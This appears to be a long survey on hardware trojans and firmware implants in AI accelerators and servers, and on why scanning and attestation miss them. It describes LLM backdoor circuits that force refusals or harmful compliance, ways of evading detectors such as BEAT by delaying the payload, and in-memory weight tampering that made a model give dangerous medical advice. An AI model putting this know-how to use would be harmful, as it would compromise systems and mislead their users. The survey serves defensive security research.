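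The paper calls the circuit "undetectable", which goes further than the evidence. The team did not run any hardware tests, but argued that electrical testing would almost never produce the combination of activations that triggers the circuit, and that its extra power use would be too small to distinguish from normal variation between chips. Both arguments are plausible, but the first holds only if the tester doesn't have the trigger, and neither applies to direct inspection of the circuit. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, co-author Swarup Bhunia says that an effective defence is possible. It would check the manufactured silicon for malicious circuitry and monitor the model's internal behaviour while it runs. Warnecke and colleagues had warned that such monitoring takes so much computation that it defeats the purpose of an accelerator.

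### Extending the attack to language models

A language model is a harder target than an image classifier because the trigger can appear anywhere in a text and the payload has to be a coherent reply, which a circuit can't produce by raising one score. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) adapts HAMLOCK to deal with both problems.

The first experiments used the old method of making one neuron respond strongly. Strengthening the signal raised the circuit's detection rate from 79% to 98%, but a scanner called WeightWatch went from barely better than guessing to almost perfect at spotting triggered inputs. The new circuit instead compares up to eight pairs of activations and switches on only if the expected one is larger in every pair, so no single activation has to be unusual.

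For the payload, the attacker edits the model to give the malicious reply when its internal values form a pattern that ordinary text should almost never produce. When the circuit detects the trigger, it writes this pattern into the computation once, and the model then generates the reply from its own parameters.

The attack made Llama-2-7B refuse 99.7% of harmless requests that contained the trigger, compared with 9.4% without the circuit. In another test, the payload got the model to comply with harmful requests 82% of the time. On the larger Llama-2-70B, the attack succeeded 78% to 96% of the time, depending on the task.

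The trigger can also be a word that the model writes. For example, a user might ask the model to recommend an AI assistant, and the backdoor would activate when the model mentions OpenAI. The accelerator processes the prompt and generates the reply in separate phases, so the circuit can ignore the word in prompts. This version worked more than 99% of the time on both models tested. Screening what users type would not catch it.

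Despite these success rates, the attack has side effects that could expose it. With the circuit active, Qwen2.5-3B refused 5.1% of ordinary requests without the trigger, up from 1.7%. A company serving millions of requests could notice the increase, although it might well blame the model. A detector called BEAT also caught 93% to 97% of the triggered harmful requests when the payload acted from the first word. Delaying the payload by 32 tokens (words or parts of words) reduced the detection rate to between 5% and 12%.

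The hardware evidence is much more limited. Amgain and colleagues added the circuit to an FPGA design that runs a model of only 260,000 parameters, so the results for models with billions of parameters must come from software that imitates the circuit. They report that the trojan adds four lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic blocks, to a design that uses about 233,000. Four seems too few for up to eight comparisons of 32-bit numbers. The design software arranges the circuit slightly differently on each run, as they acknowledge, so the net difference may understate the trojan's real size.

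### Sabotage that needs no knowledge of the model

An attacker who only wants a chip to make mistakes doesn't need to see the model. Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026), in *FINN-Tro*, attacked FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a neural network into an accelerator design for an FPGA. Their attacker is an employee on the development team, or someone who controls part of the compiler's software. The altered compiler adds an image counter to the network's last layer. After a set number of images, the trojan raises one class's score, lowers it, or swaps the scores of two classes.

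FINN checks a design by giving it a single input and comparing the result with the correct one. It resets the design for every check, so the trojan's image counter never gets beyond one. The team set their trojan to activate at the fifth image, so FINN's checks did not detect it.

The experiments used two small networks on an inexpensive FPGA board. In the most destructive setting, the trojan gave every image after the fourth the same label. Accuracy fell from 93% to 10% on handwritten digits and from 84% to 10% on small photographs, which is no better than random guessing among ten classes, and any user would notice it immediately. The mildest setting lowered the score of one class on every fifth image. This reduced accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which a user could easily mistake for a slightly worse model. The trojan needed up to 7.5% more flip-flops, the circuits that hold single bits,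 and up to 6.7% more lookup tables. These increases are large for this field, and anyone with a clean version of the design could see them.

Testing the finished board for longer, without resetting it, would expose a hidden circuit that triggers at a low count. The digit network processes about 738,000 images per second, so a billion images would take 23 minutes. The photograph network processes only about 2,000 per second, so the same test would take almost six days. An attacker could set the trigger count even higher by adding a few bits to the counter.

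*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* describes an ageing attack that adds no circuit, not even a counter. Swapping two input wires of an adder leaves its results unchanged, because the order of the inputs doesn't affect the sum, but it changes which transistors stay switched on longest. One of the two kinds of transistor in these circuits wears out while its input is 0, which makes it slower. The attacker swaps wires to concentrate this wear on a few transistors along the slowest path through a multiplier.

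Manufacturers leave some spare time in each clock cycle to allow for normal ageing. Eventually the rewired multiplier uses up this margin, and the chip starts reading results before they are ready. Factory tests miss the change because the logic is correct and the transistors are still new.

In simulations of a 22-nanometre process, an 8-bit multiplier with every adder rewired gave late results for 16% of all possible inputs after four years. Two earlier ageing attacks reached 7% and 2%. The accuracy of image classifiers hardly changed in the first years, then dropped by 55% in one example and 64% in the worst case. The accuracy of BERT, a small language model, fell by about 15% on a task with only two possible answers. Larger losses are likely on harder language tasks, according to the paper.

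This simplicity leaves the attacker with almost no control. They cannot choose which answers will be wrong, and the timing of the damage depends on how the owner uses the chip. The largest effects also require rewiring all the adders, which makes the change easier to spot by inspection, according to the paper. Rewiring only the slowest route produced errors on 3% of inputs instead of 16%. All of these figures depend on a mathematical model of ageing, because nobody has made such a chip and observed it for four years.

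### A clean chip and a rigged model

Wrong answers that appear on only one type of chip do not prove that the chip contains a trojan. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), Möller, Imgrund and colleagues produced this effect on unmodified Nvidia GPUs by altering only the model.

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can affect the total. In one test, for a calculation whose exact answer is 1, an A100 GPU returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. Such differences are normally harmless. To exploit them, an attacker adjusts the model until a chosen picture lies almost exactly on the boundary between two classes, then makes further small changes until rounding differences cause the two GPUs to classify it differently. A company might test the model on its development machines, where the picture gets the right label, and then run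 it on production machines, where it gets the wrong one.

The experiments covered three image classifiers on five GPU configurations, including the H100 and A100. The attack succeeded more than 94% of the time for every pair of configurations except an A100 and a virtual partition of an A100, which gave identical results on one of the models. The models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. However, the backdoor works only for images the attacker has chosen in advance, and it became ineffective with more than four of them. After a single step of further training on clean data, it survived in at most 6% of cases.

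Here the altered parameters are in the file, so comparing the file with a trusted original would expose the change. Testing the model's behaviour might miss it unless the tester used the right GPU and picture. The result also complicates the search for real trojans, because one of the few tests available to a buyer is to compare a suspect accelerator's outputs with those of another machine, and Möller and colleagues show that two clean machines can give different outputs for the same picture.

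### From test boards to data-centre GPUs

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Measured effect | Extra circuitry | How far tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Chip, with values loaded later | 78% of triggered stop signs misread | 0.24% | FPGA |
| Amgain and colleagues, HAMLOCK | Model and chip | 93–100% of triggered images misclassified | Up to 0.1% of area | Circuit design, no chip made |
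| Amgain and colleagues, language models | Model and chip | 69–99.9% success on triggered prompts | Four lookup tables (net) | FPGA design for a tiny model |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Compiler | Accuracy down 0.9 to 83 points | Up to 7.5% more flip-flops | FPGA |
| *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* | Wiring of adders | Accuracy down by up to 64% after four years | None | Simulation |
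| Möller and colleagues | Model only | Over 94% for nearly all GPU pairs | None | Five Nvidia GPU configurations |

None of these teams put a hidden circuit into a data-centre GPU, so the success rates and overheads in the table come from much simpler machines. The only experiment on such GPUs used unmodified chips and image classifiers, and the only one on large language models had no matching hardware. The lack of tests on altered GPUs is weak evidence about whether the attack is possible, because a university team has no way of getting an altered Nvidia GPU made.

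The targeted attacks would be harder on a GPU. The trojan in *Evil from Within* finds its parameters by their memory addresses, which on a GPU can change whenever the software does. A large model is also spread over many GPUs, and its owner may update it often. HAMLOCK excludes commercial GPUs because it focuses on small, low-power devices. For accelerators that run many different models, it proposes that the supplier's compiler send the altered neurons to the infected parts of the chip. On a GPU, this would require control over the vendor's software as well as its hardware. The vendor has that control, but a foundry employee doesn't have the software or the customer's model.

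The ageing attack avoids all of this, since multipliers are everywhere in a GPU and the attacker doesn't need to know what they are calculating. A foundry employee could more plausibly rewire adders than plant a backdoor for one particular model, but the only effect would be that the chips wear out early.

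## Hidden code in the firmware of AI servers: implants found and attacks demonstrated

An attacker can hide code in a server's firmware without help from anyone at the foundry. Write access to one memory chip is enough, and the attacker can sometimes get it over a network. The code can also be far more elaborate than a circuit that has to fit into a gap in a chip's layout. Attackers have hidden code in the firmware of ordinary computers for more than a decade, so the evidence includes real attacks as well as laboratory demonstrations.

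### The small computers inside an AI server

Nvidia's DGX H100, a typical AI server, has eight GPUs, two main processors, ten network adapters and ten solid-state drives. Each adapter and drive has a controller that runs its own firmware, and each GPU has several such controllers. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) counted 8.9 million lines of C in the firmware of a BMC, the controller used to administer a server remotely. A default build of the Linux kernel has 6.5 million lines.

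The main processor starts by running the boot firmware, usually called UEFI, from a flash chip on the mainboard. UEFI prepares the hardware and loads the operating system, so malicious code in it can alter the operating system before any security software is running. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk doesn't remove this code, because it is stored on the flash chip. The processor also contains microcode, low-level code that determines how it carries out some of its instructions. AMD and Intel correct mistakes in microcode with updates, which the machine must reload at every start.

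The baseboard management controller (BMC) has more access to the server than any other controller on the board. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) describes it as a separate machine with its own processor, memory, flash and accounts. Anyone who logs in to it can use the server's keyboard and screen, install firmware, and start the machine from a disk image of their choice. Some models can also read the server's main memory. In 2019, researchers used one of these, HPE's iLO4, to read encryption keys from the memory of a locked server.

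On servers with HPE's controller or the open-source OpenBMC, an intruder who has taken over the operating system can also move into the BMC, because a program with root rights can administer it without a password. The intruder can then stay there while the owner reinstalls everything else. Moore describes a third way in, through the management bus that connects the BMC to power supplies, network cards and GPU boards. Nothing on this bus checks the sender's identity, so a counterfeit or second-hand part could attack the BMC from inside the case.

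Network cards, drives and GPUs use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the server's main memory without going through the processor. A hardware unit called the IOMMU can confine each device to the memory that the operating system has assigned to it. Without that restriction, malicious firmware in a network card could read or change almost anything in main memory. Many AI data centres use a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system that takes over networking, encryption and security tasks from the server.

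A drive's controller handles every file the server stores, including model files. Malicious firmware in the controller could return an altered file or keep data in an area the operating system can't access. If the server encrypts files before writing them, the firmware can do much less with them.

Nvidia told a conference in 2024 that each of its chips has between 10 and 40 small processor cores based on RISC-V, an open processor design. Some start the chip and check firmware signatures, while others set up the memory, adjust power and clock speed, or handle encryption keys. The GPU System Processor does much of the work that the driver on the main processor used to do, such as allocating GPU memory. Malicious code in it could probably read and alter the model's weights and the users' prompts. Malicious code in the power controller could slow the chip or shut it down, but whether it could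 also read data depends on internal barriers that Nvidia has not fully described in public.

Some GPU firmware is stored in flash memory on the GPU's board, but the driver loads the System Processor's firmware from the server's disk at each start. To persist, an implant in that firmware would have to remain on the disk and pass the signature check.

| Controller or code | Normal job | What malicious code there could reach |
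|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware (UEFI) | Starts the main processor, loads the operating system | The operating system and every program on it |
| Processor microcode | Carries out some instructions | The results of those instructions, and barriers between programs |
| BMC | Remote administration | Screen, keyboard, power, boot disk, other firmware; main memory on some servers |
| Network card or DPU | Network traffic, often encryption | Traffic, and main memory unless the IOMMU blocks it |
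| Drive controller | Reads and writes files | Unencrypted files, including model files |
| GPU controllers | Start-up, power, memory, security | From clock speed to all of GPU memory, depending on the controller |

### Four implants found in ordinary computers

In February 2015, the Russian security firm Kaspersky described a hacking group it called the Equation Group. The group's tools included two modules that rewrote the firmware of hard drives from Seagate, Western Digital, Samsung and other makers. The new firmware could keep a hidden storage area that survived formatting the disk and reinstalling the operating system. Kaspersky did not attribute the group to a country, but a former employee of the US National Security Agency told Reuters that the analysis was correct.

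Kaspersky found the modules among the group's ordinary Windows malware, not by reading the firmware of infected drives. Reading that firmware is difficult because most drives have a command for writing it but none for reading it back. The older module dated from 2010, about five years before publication. Kaspersky saw the module on only a handful of the group's victims, and it is unknown how long any one drive had carried the altered firmware.

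LoJax was the first boot-firmware implant found in a real attack. The Slovak firm ESET described it in September 2018 and attributed it to Sednit, also known as Fancy Bear, a group that the US government links to Russian military intelligence. ESET had been tracking doctored copies of LoJack, an anti-theft program for laptops. On some victims' machines, it also found tools for reading and rewriting the boot firmware, and it confirmed that the attackers had rewritten the firmware at least once. The implant put the malware back on the disk whenever Windows started. It depended on mainboards with weak write protection. The campaign had probably been running for more than a year.

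In January 2022, Kaspersky reported finding the MoonBounce implant on a single machine. The attackers had modified an existing component of the boot firmware instead of adding one, and the implant loaded the rest of the malware only into memory, leaving nothing on the disk. Kaspersky detected it with a firmware scanner that its antivirus products had included since 2019. The company dated the implant to the spring of 2021 and attributed it to APT41, a Chinese-speaking group, but could not establish how the attackers had got in.

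The fourth case, iLOBleed, matters most for servers. It ran in HPE's iLO4, the BMC that researchers had used to read main memory. The Iranian security firm Amnpardaz reported it in December 2021, after attackers had used it to wipe servers' disks. According to Moore, it had been there since about 2020. When an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, iLOBleed faked the upgrade and remained in place. Administrators have little chance of noticing this, because the only version number they see comes from the controller itself.

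| Implant | Where it was | How it came to light | Time before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation Group modules | Hard-drive firmware | Analysis of the group's Windows malware | About five years for the older module |
| LoJax | Boot firmware | Doctored anti-theft software on the same machines | Probably more than a year |
| MoonBounce | Boot firmware | A firmware scanner | Less than a year |
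| iLOBleed | BMC | Investigation of attacks that wiped disks | About a year or more |

Three of these implants were discovered because they left ordinary malware on the machine or destroyed data. Only MoonBounce was found by a tool that looks at firmware. We therefore can't estimate how common such implants are from these four cases, because an implant that quietly copied data and left the disk alone would have been much less likely to appear in the table.

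None of the four provides evidence of tampering at the factory, either. Where investigators could reconstruct the attack, the intruders first broke into the computer, then used the firmware to keep their access. An AI company would also have to worry about an ordinary intrusion leaving malicious code in the firmware that survives the clean-up.

### Signature checks that failed

Firmware signing is meant to prevent intruders from installing their own firmware, but the signature check is itself code or circuitry and can contain errors. In 2025, researchers showed that the checks of two large suppliers were flawed.

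Signing works only if nobody can make a second file with the same fingerprint. AMD calculated the fingerprints of its microcode with a method that is secure only if its key stays secret. Researchers at Google discovered that AMD had used an example key from a public US standard in successive processor generations. This let them write microcode that the processor accepted as AMD's. To demonstrate the flaw, which they named EntrySign, they made the processor's random-number instruction return the number 4 every time. Becker and colleagues had needed to alter a chip's layout to weaken its random number generator, but the Google researchers did it with a software update.

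The EntrySign flaw affected AMD's processors from the first Zen generation, which went on sale in 2017, to Zen 5. It extends to AI hardware because Nvidia's DGX A100 server uses AMD processors. An attacker first needs control of the operating system. The false microcode disappears when the machine loses power, so EntrySign alone would not create a lasting implant, but malicious boot firmware could reload the microcode at each start. The flaw is more worrying on rented servers, because AMD sells a feature meant to protect a customer's data even from the server's owner, and an owner could undermine it with false microcode. AMD has distributed a fix.

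Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers, had a similar problem with its BMCs. In January 2025 it fixed a flaw that Nvidia's security researchers had found in its firmware update check. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) then showed how to bypass the fix. The update file itself listed the parts that the signature covered. By changing this list, Ivanov could make the controller check an untouched copy of the original code while it installed his version.

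He found a related flaw in another Supermicro board that has a "root of trust", a hardware feature meant to let only approved code start. On this board the feature checked only the first stage of the BMC's start-up code, so a modified kernel still ran. Supermicro issued another patch, but Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reports that it was also incomplete. A year after the first patch, he was still writing about the same design in *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026).

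To use these flaws, an attacker must have administrator access to the BMC or trick an administrator into installing a malicious update. Ivanov's demonstrations used general-purpose server boards, not GPU servers. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in the official record from Supermicro (2025) that it knew of no exploitation. The flaws are unrelated to the disputed press reports about spy chips on Supermicro boards. The flaws do weaken the standard advice to keep firmware up to date, because a customer who promptly installed every fix would still have been vulnerable for much of the year.

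### How attackers could reach the BMC

Attackers can often get administrator access to a BMC without much difficulty. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* examines BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. Working without the source code, NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. One exploit ran code on the controller during login, before the attacker had given a password. This attack was easier because the firmware lacked several protections that have been standard in ordinary software for years.

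From the BMC, the team got into the server itself. They used the remote keyboard and screen to change its start-up settings and thereby get a command line on the operating system without a password. They also turned off Secure Boot, which makes UEFI refuse unsigned operating-system loaders, by writing directly to the flash chip that holds the boot firmware's settings. Nvidia confirmed in tests that this works. AMI fixed the flaws, and Nvidia issued its own warnings because some of its products use the same firmware. The DGX H100 is among the Nvidia systems that depend on a BMC.

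In January 2024 Nvidia patched another flaw, this one in the BMC of its DGX A100 AI server, that let an attacker run code without logging in. Eclypsium (2024), a firm that sells firmware security, said an attacker could have used it to leave a lasting backdoor in the BMC, with control over the models and training data on the server. This is a reasonable inference from how BMCs work, but Eclypsium made it in a product announcement and did not describe an actual attack.

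HD Moore, who runs the security firm runZero, presented the broadest survey at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, reporting more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI and OpenBMC among the affected products. The firm is withholding technical details until manufacturers have had time to respond. Moore also scanned the internet and found about 86,000 exposed BMCs, 54% of which had at least one of the flaws, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Of more than 120,000 BMCs inside company networks, 29% had a critical flaw.

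Moore's slides give a slightly lower count of 83,659 exposed controllers, which excludes 27,796 machines that were probably decoys. *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in July that a separate survey by the firm Lava had found fewer than half as many. Both counts are embarrassing, because everyone who gives advice on BMCs says to keep them off the internet.

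Some of the flaws are old. In 2013, the security researcher Dan Farmer publicised one in the common protocol for managing BMCs, which requires the controller to send a scrambled version of a user's password before the user has proved their identity. An attacker can then check password guesses against it offline. In 2026, 24,129 of the 40,634 exposed machines that responded to the protocol still sent the scrambled password, and 697 accepted a connection with no password.

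These surveys cover servers of all kinds and don't show what share of the exposed machines contain AI accelerators. A large AI company is also more likely than a small firm to keep its BMCs on an isolated network. But finding flaws is becoming easier. Moore used language models to help him examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, which took 38 billion tokens in one month and produced 123 confirmed findings. An attacker could use the same method and would have no reason to wait for manufacturers to fix the flaws.

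Renting servers adds another risk, because a previous customer may have altered the firmware. Eclypsium reported in 2019 that it had rented a whole server from a cloud provider, made a harmless change to its BMC firmware and returned it. When it rented the same server again, the change was still there. Eclypsium called the problem Cloudborne. The provider responded by reinstalling BMC firmware between customers, but AI companies that rent GPUs still have to rely on each provider to do this properly.

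### Changing a model while it runs

The laboratory trojans in AI accelerators could swap a model's parameters after the owner had checked the file, but they needed an altered chip. In October 2026, Eclypsium obtained a similar result on an unmodified Nvidia platform by changing the weights once they were in memory. Garland (2026) announced in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that Nvidia took part in the demonstration.

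Eclypsium's researchers had already done some of the preparatory work. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael got around the signature check on Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU and installed a bootkit, malicious code that runs before the device's operating system. They describe it as the first known bootkit for a DPU. From there, they used DMA to attack the memory of the server the DPU was supposed to protect.

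In the October demonstration, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another example, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical care at once. The attack took less than a minute and users would have noticed nothing, according to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. Attackers could also bias a model that writes software towards insecure code, according to Eclypsium's report, quoted by Geller (2026) in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*.

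Checking the model file doesn't detect this attack, just as it doesn't detect the laboratory trojans. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's term for this problem, an "integrity gap" between the file the owner verified and the weights that produce the answers. Reloading the model would restore the correct weights, but an implant in the DPU or BMC could then change them again.

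According to Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, the attacker needs access to the server's DPU or BMC, technical knowledge, and disabled security settings. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer presumably also needs a copy of the model to work out which weights to change. A copy is easy to get if anyone can download the model, but much harder if a company keeps it secret.

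Nvidia replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block the route. The reply is consistent with Kalaycı's list and probably refers at least in part to the IOMMU, the standard barrier against DMA attacks. If so, the protection helps only where owners have turned it on. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), which covers a different attack, notes that the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings, though large operators may well change that. The IOMMU isn't a complete defence even when it is on. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* describes how researchers took over such a computer by flipping bits in the GPU's memory. The IOMMU also does nothing against an intruder who already controls the server's operating system, which Geller calls the easiest target.

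Eclypsium has a commercial interest in these findings, because it sells firmware monitoring for GPUs and AI data centres. It also joined Nvidia's programme for startups in December 2025. But two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings for CNN, which first published the story, and considered them credible. It is also uncontroversial that a device that can write to memory can change the numbers stored there. The demonstration doesn't show how many AI data centres use settings that leave them open to the attack.

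### No known implant in an AI accelerator's own firmware

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a malicious implant in the firmware of an AI accelerator. The closest cases are the BlueField-3 bootkit, which researchers built for a network device, and iLOBleed, a real attack on the BMC of ordinary servers.

Malware can run on a GPU or hide in its memory, like any other program. In 2021, for example, someone on a hacker forum offered a technique for hiding malware in the memory of graphics cards. Such code is gone once the power is off, and it doesn't alter the firmware of the GPU's controllers. In 2024 Eclypsium wrote that criminals were already "utilizing malware code in GPUs", which could suggest altered firmware, but the company didn't give a case.

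The lack of known cases is weak evidence that these implants are rare. Outsiders have few ways to read the code that a GPU's controllers are running, and antivirus programs don't examine it. Hard drives are far simpler and more familiar, yet Kaspersky learned of the Equation Group's hard drive firmware only because it found the Windows program that installed it.

A better reason for doubt is that most attackers have easier options. Nvidia's controllers check signatures on their firmware, so an outsider would have to steal a key or find a flaw like AMD's. Someone who wants to steal or alter a model can try the operating system or the BMC first, and the Eclypsium demonstration changed a model's answers without touching the GPU's firmware. Accelerator firmware would appeal mainly to an attacker who expects the owner to secure everything else, or who can get malicious code signed by Nvidia.

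## Why antivirus and code inspection miss hardware backdoors

Antivirus programs search for malicious software on the computer they run on. A typical one reads each file through the operating system and compares its contents with a database of byte patterns from known malware. These patterns are also called signatures, but they are unrelated to the cryptographic signatures on firmware. The program checks memory in much the same way. To catch new malware that isn't in the database yet, it also monitors running programs for suspicious behaviour, such as encrypting hundreds of files in a minute.

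Antivirus and code inspection can't find a hidden circuit, because a circuit isn't in any file or memory location. A2, the trojan that counts events with a capacitor, has no bytes to compare with a database. At best, an antivirus program could notice its effects. The program that triggers A2 divides by zero over and over, which looks like a bug. It then has full privileges and can switch the antivirus off. The trojans that corrupt a neural network's answers don't make any software behave oddly.

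Firmware implants are code, so an antivirus program could recognise one if it could read it. But the operating system usually can't read the memory of a BMC or a drive controller. If a controller has a command for reading its firmware, the firmware itself carries out that command, so an implant can return a saved copy of the clean version. The iLOBleed implant similarly deceived administrators by faking firmware upgrades. An implant in the boot firmware can alter the operating system, which may then give the antivirus program clean-looking data when it tries to read an infected file.

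Some antivirus products now also check the boot firmware and can find implants there. Microsoft (2020) added a scanner to the antivirus program in Windows 10 that reads the firmware from its flash chip through the mainboard's chipset and examines the files inside. A similar product from Kaspersky found the MoonBounce implant. But Microsoft's scanner covers only the boot firmware, not the separate firmware of the BMC, drives, network cards and GPUs. It also runs on Windows, while most AI servers run Linux. And because it runs on the suspect machine, an implant that controls the operating system could interfere with it.

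### Clean source code and a malicious program

Reading the source code can miss a backdoor, even though it seems more thorough than scanning for known patterns. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed why in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He put his backdoor in the compiler, the program that translates the source code programmers write into the machine code the processor runs.

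Thompson first changed the compiler so that it recognised the source code of Unix's login program and added a secret password when translating it. The login program's source code stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen the trick. The compiler also translated its own source code, so Thompson added a second change that made it recognise that code and insert both changes again. After building this version once, he could delete both changes from the source code. From then on, the compiler's clean source code produced a malicious compiler, which produced a malicious login program.

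Thompson's original attack took only 99 lines of code and a 20-line script, both from June 1975. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), a post on the blog research!rsc, describes running the code, which Thompson supplied, on a simulated Unix machine. The compiler grew from 10,724 to 12,918 bytes.

Thompson also tried the backdoor on another group at Bell Labs, who copied the compiler without knowing what was in it. They noticed something was wrong because a bug made the compiler slightly bigger each time it compiled itself. They could not have found the backdoor by reading the source code. Thompson's code also did nothing when someone asked the compiler to print an intermediate version of a program, where the inserted lines would have been visible. Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* adds that the compiler tampered with the disassembler, the tool for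 reading machine code. The code on research!rsc doesn't do that, so this detail may come from another version or from retelling.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a good defence for compilers. Suppose you have a suspect compiler and its source code. You compile the source with an unrelated compiler to get a second version of the suspect compiler. The two versions contain different bytes but should behave the same way. You then use the second version to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its source, the result will match the suspect compiler bit for bit. An attacker could defeat this only by planting a compatible backdoor in the unrelated compiler, which the defender chooses. Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the widely used GCC.

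A match proves only that the program corresponds to its source code, which someone still has to read. Wheeler mentions that in 2016 programmers discovered a Microsoft compiler quietly adding data-collection calls to the programs it built. His method would not typically catch this behavior.

### Firmware that outsiders cannot read

Wheeler's method requires source code, which the makers of AI accelerators generally keep secret for their firmware. It also requires a build that produces identical bytes every time, and research!rsc describes how easily a file name or the current date can change them. Even for open-source systems such as Linux, hardly anyone checks that the programs people download match the published source.

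Experts who lack the source code can still analyse the machine code, which is how Nvidia's security researchers found the flaws in AMI's BMC firmware. But finding some flaws is much easier than showing that nothing else is there, especially in a program as long as a BMC's firmware. Some makers also encrypt their firmware, so a copy of the flash chip's contents looks like random data to anyone without the key. Encryption protects trade secrets and hinders attackers, but it would also hide a backdoor.

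Software can read the code in a boot ROM only if the designer left a way to do so, and a backdoored ROM could presumably return false contents. Below the firmware is microcode, where Thompson predicted that a well-installed bug would be "almost impossible to detect". The Google researchers rigged an AMD processor's random numbers through its microcode, and even a perfect review of the operating system and all its programs would not have revealed the cause.

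### Reading the flash chip and comparing it

A technician can bypass a compromised controller by switching the server off, connecting a reader to the flash chip and copying the contents. An implant that isn't running can't falsify the copy. The technician then compares the copy with a known-good image from the manufacturer, leaving out areas for settings and logs, which change in normal use. The comparison would reveal changed code even if no antivirus company had ever seen it. This should work well against implants like LoJax and MoonBounce, which altered the boot firmware after the computer had left the factory.

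The method can't check controllers that keep their firmware in memory inside the chip, where a reader can't connect to it. AMD's microcode updates and the firmware of Nvidia's GPU System Processor reload at each start, so someone also has to check the files they come from. Checking by hand is slow because one AI server contains dozens of controllers and a large AI company has thousands of servers. Inspecting a random sample would probably find an implant on every server, but not one that an attacker put on a single machine.

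Comparing a chip's firmware with a known-good image also works only if whoever supplies the image is honest. If the manufacturer put the backdoor in its official firmware, the two will be identical.

Signature checks automate part of this work by making the device reject code that wasn't signed with the right key. Secure Boot applies these checks when a computer starts. Microsoft explains that equipment makers sign code with their own keys, and a central authority, usually Microsoft's, vouches for those keys. A buyer therefore relies on each of these firms to keep its keys safe and to sign only harmless code. The checks can also fail, as they did in AMD's processors and Supermicro's BMCs.

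### What attestation proves

Signature checks block unapproved code, but they don't tell the owner which approved code is running. Measured boot provides a record. Before each stage of the start-up process hands over to the next, it computes the next stage's fingerprint and adds it to a protected register. Software can't simply overwrite the register. It can only update it by the rule

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next stage)

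where the hash is the function that produces fingerprints. If any stage changes, the final value changes too, and code that runs later can't restore the value that clean firmware would have given. Measured boot doesn't stop anything from running.

Attestation sends this record to someone else. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how Nvidia's data-centre GPUs do this. After the boot ROM has checked the next piece of firmware, the GPU makes a signing key from the fingerprints of its firmware and a secret that Nvidia fused into the chip. The customer sends a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing the fingerprints and that number. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old report. The customer checks a chain of five certificates leading back to Nvidia and compares the fingerprints with a list of permitted values.

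A GPU should fail this test if an outsider has altered its firmware, which makes the test better than relying on the version number the firmware reports.

But almost every part of the test comes from Nvidia. The company makes the boot ROM, installs the secret and issues the root certificate. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), an Nvidia service also supplies the permitted values. If Nvidia shipped official firmware with a backdoor, the fingerprints would still match, because Nvidia would have calculated the permitted values from the same code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises this problem for treaties between rival states and suggests that the designer's authority to sign firmware updates may have to be revocable.

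Attestation also covers only code. A trojan like A2 changes no firmware, so a chip that contained one would give the same report as a clean chip. A hidden circuit could also falsify the report. If it sat between the part that computes fingerprints and the part that signs them, it could replace the fingerprint of malicious firmware with a stored copy of the right one. The chip would then sign that copy with its own key, so the signature would be genuine. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a trojan in a GPU, but it would need no knowledge of the customer's model, unlike most trojans that researchers have designed for AI accelerators.

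The fingerprints show the firmware only as it was when it loaded, so they also don't rule out later changes in memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requesting reports at random times and requiring fast answers, which would give a cheater less time to swap the approved firmware back in.

Authors who rely on attestation acknowledge much of this. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the processor maker's keys and undisclosed firmware flaws among the things attestation takes for granted.

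### TEE.fail, a physical attack on attestation

In October 2025, researchers showed that a person with access to the server can forge attestation reports without any backdoor. They attacked trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas where a customer's program can run on someone else's server without letting the server's owner read its data. The customer uses attestation reports to check that this protection is on. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on a server with Nvidia GPUs, the customer checks both a report from the Intel processor and one from the GPU.

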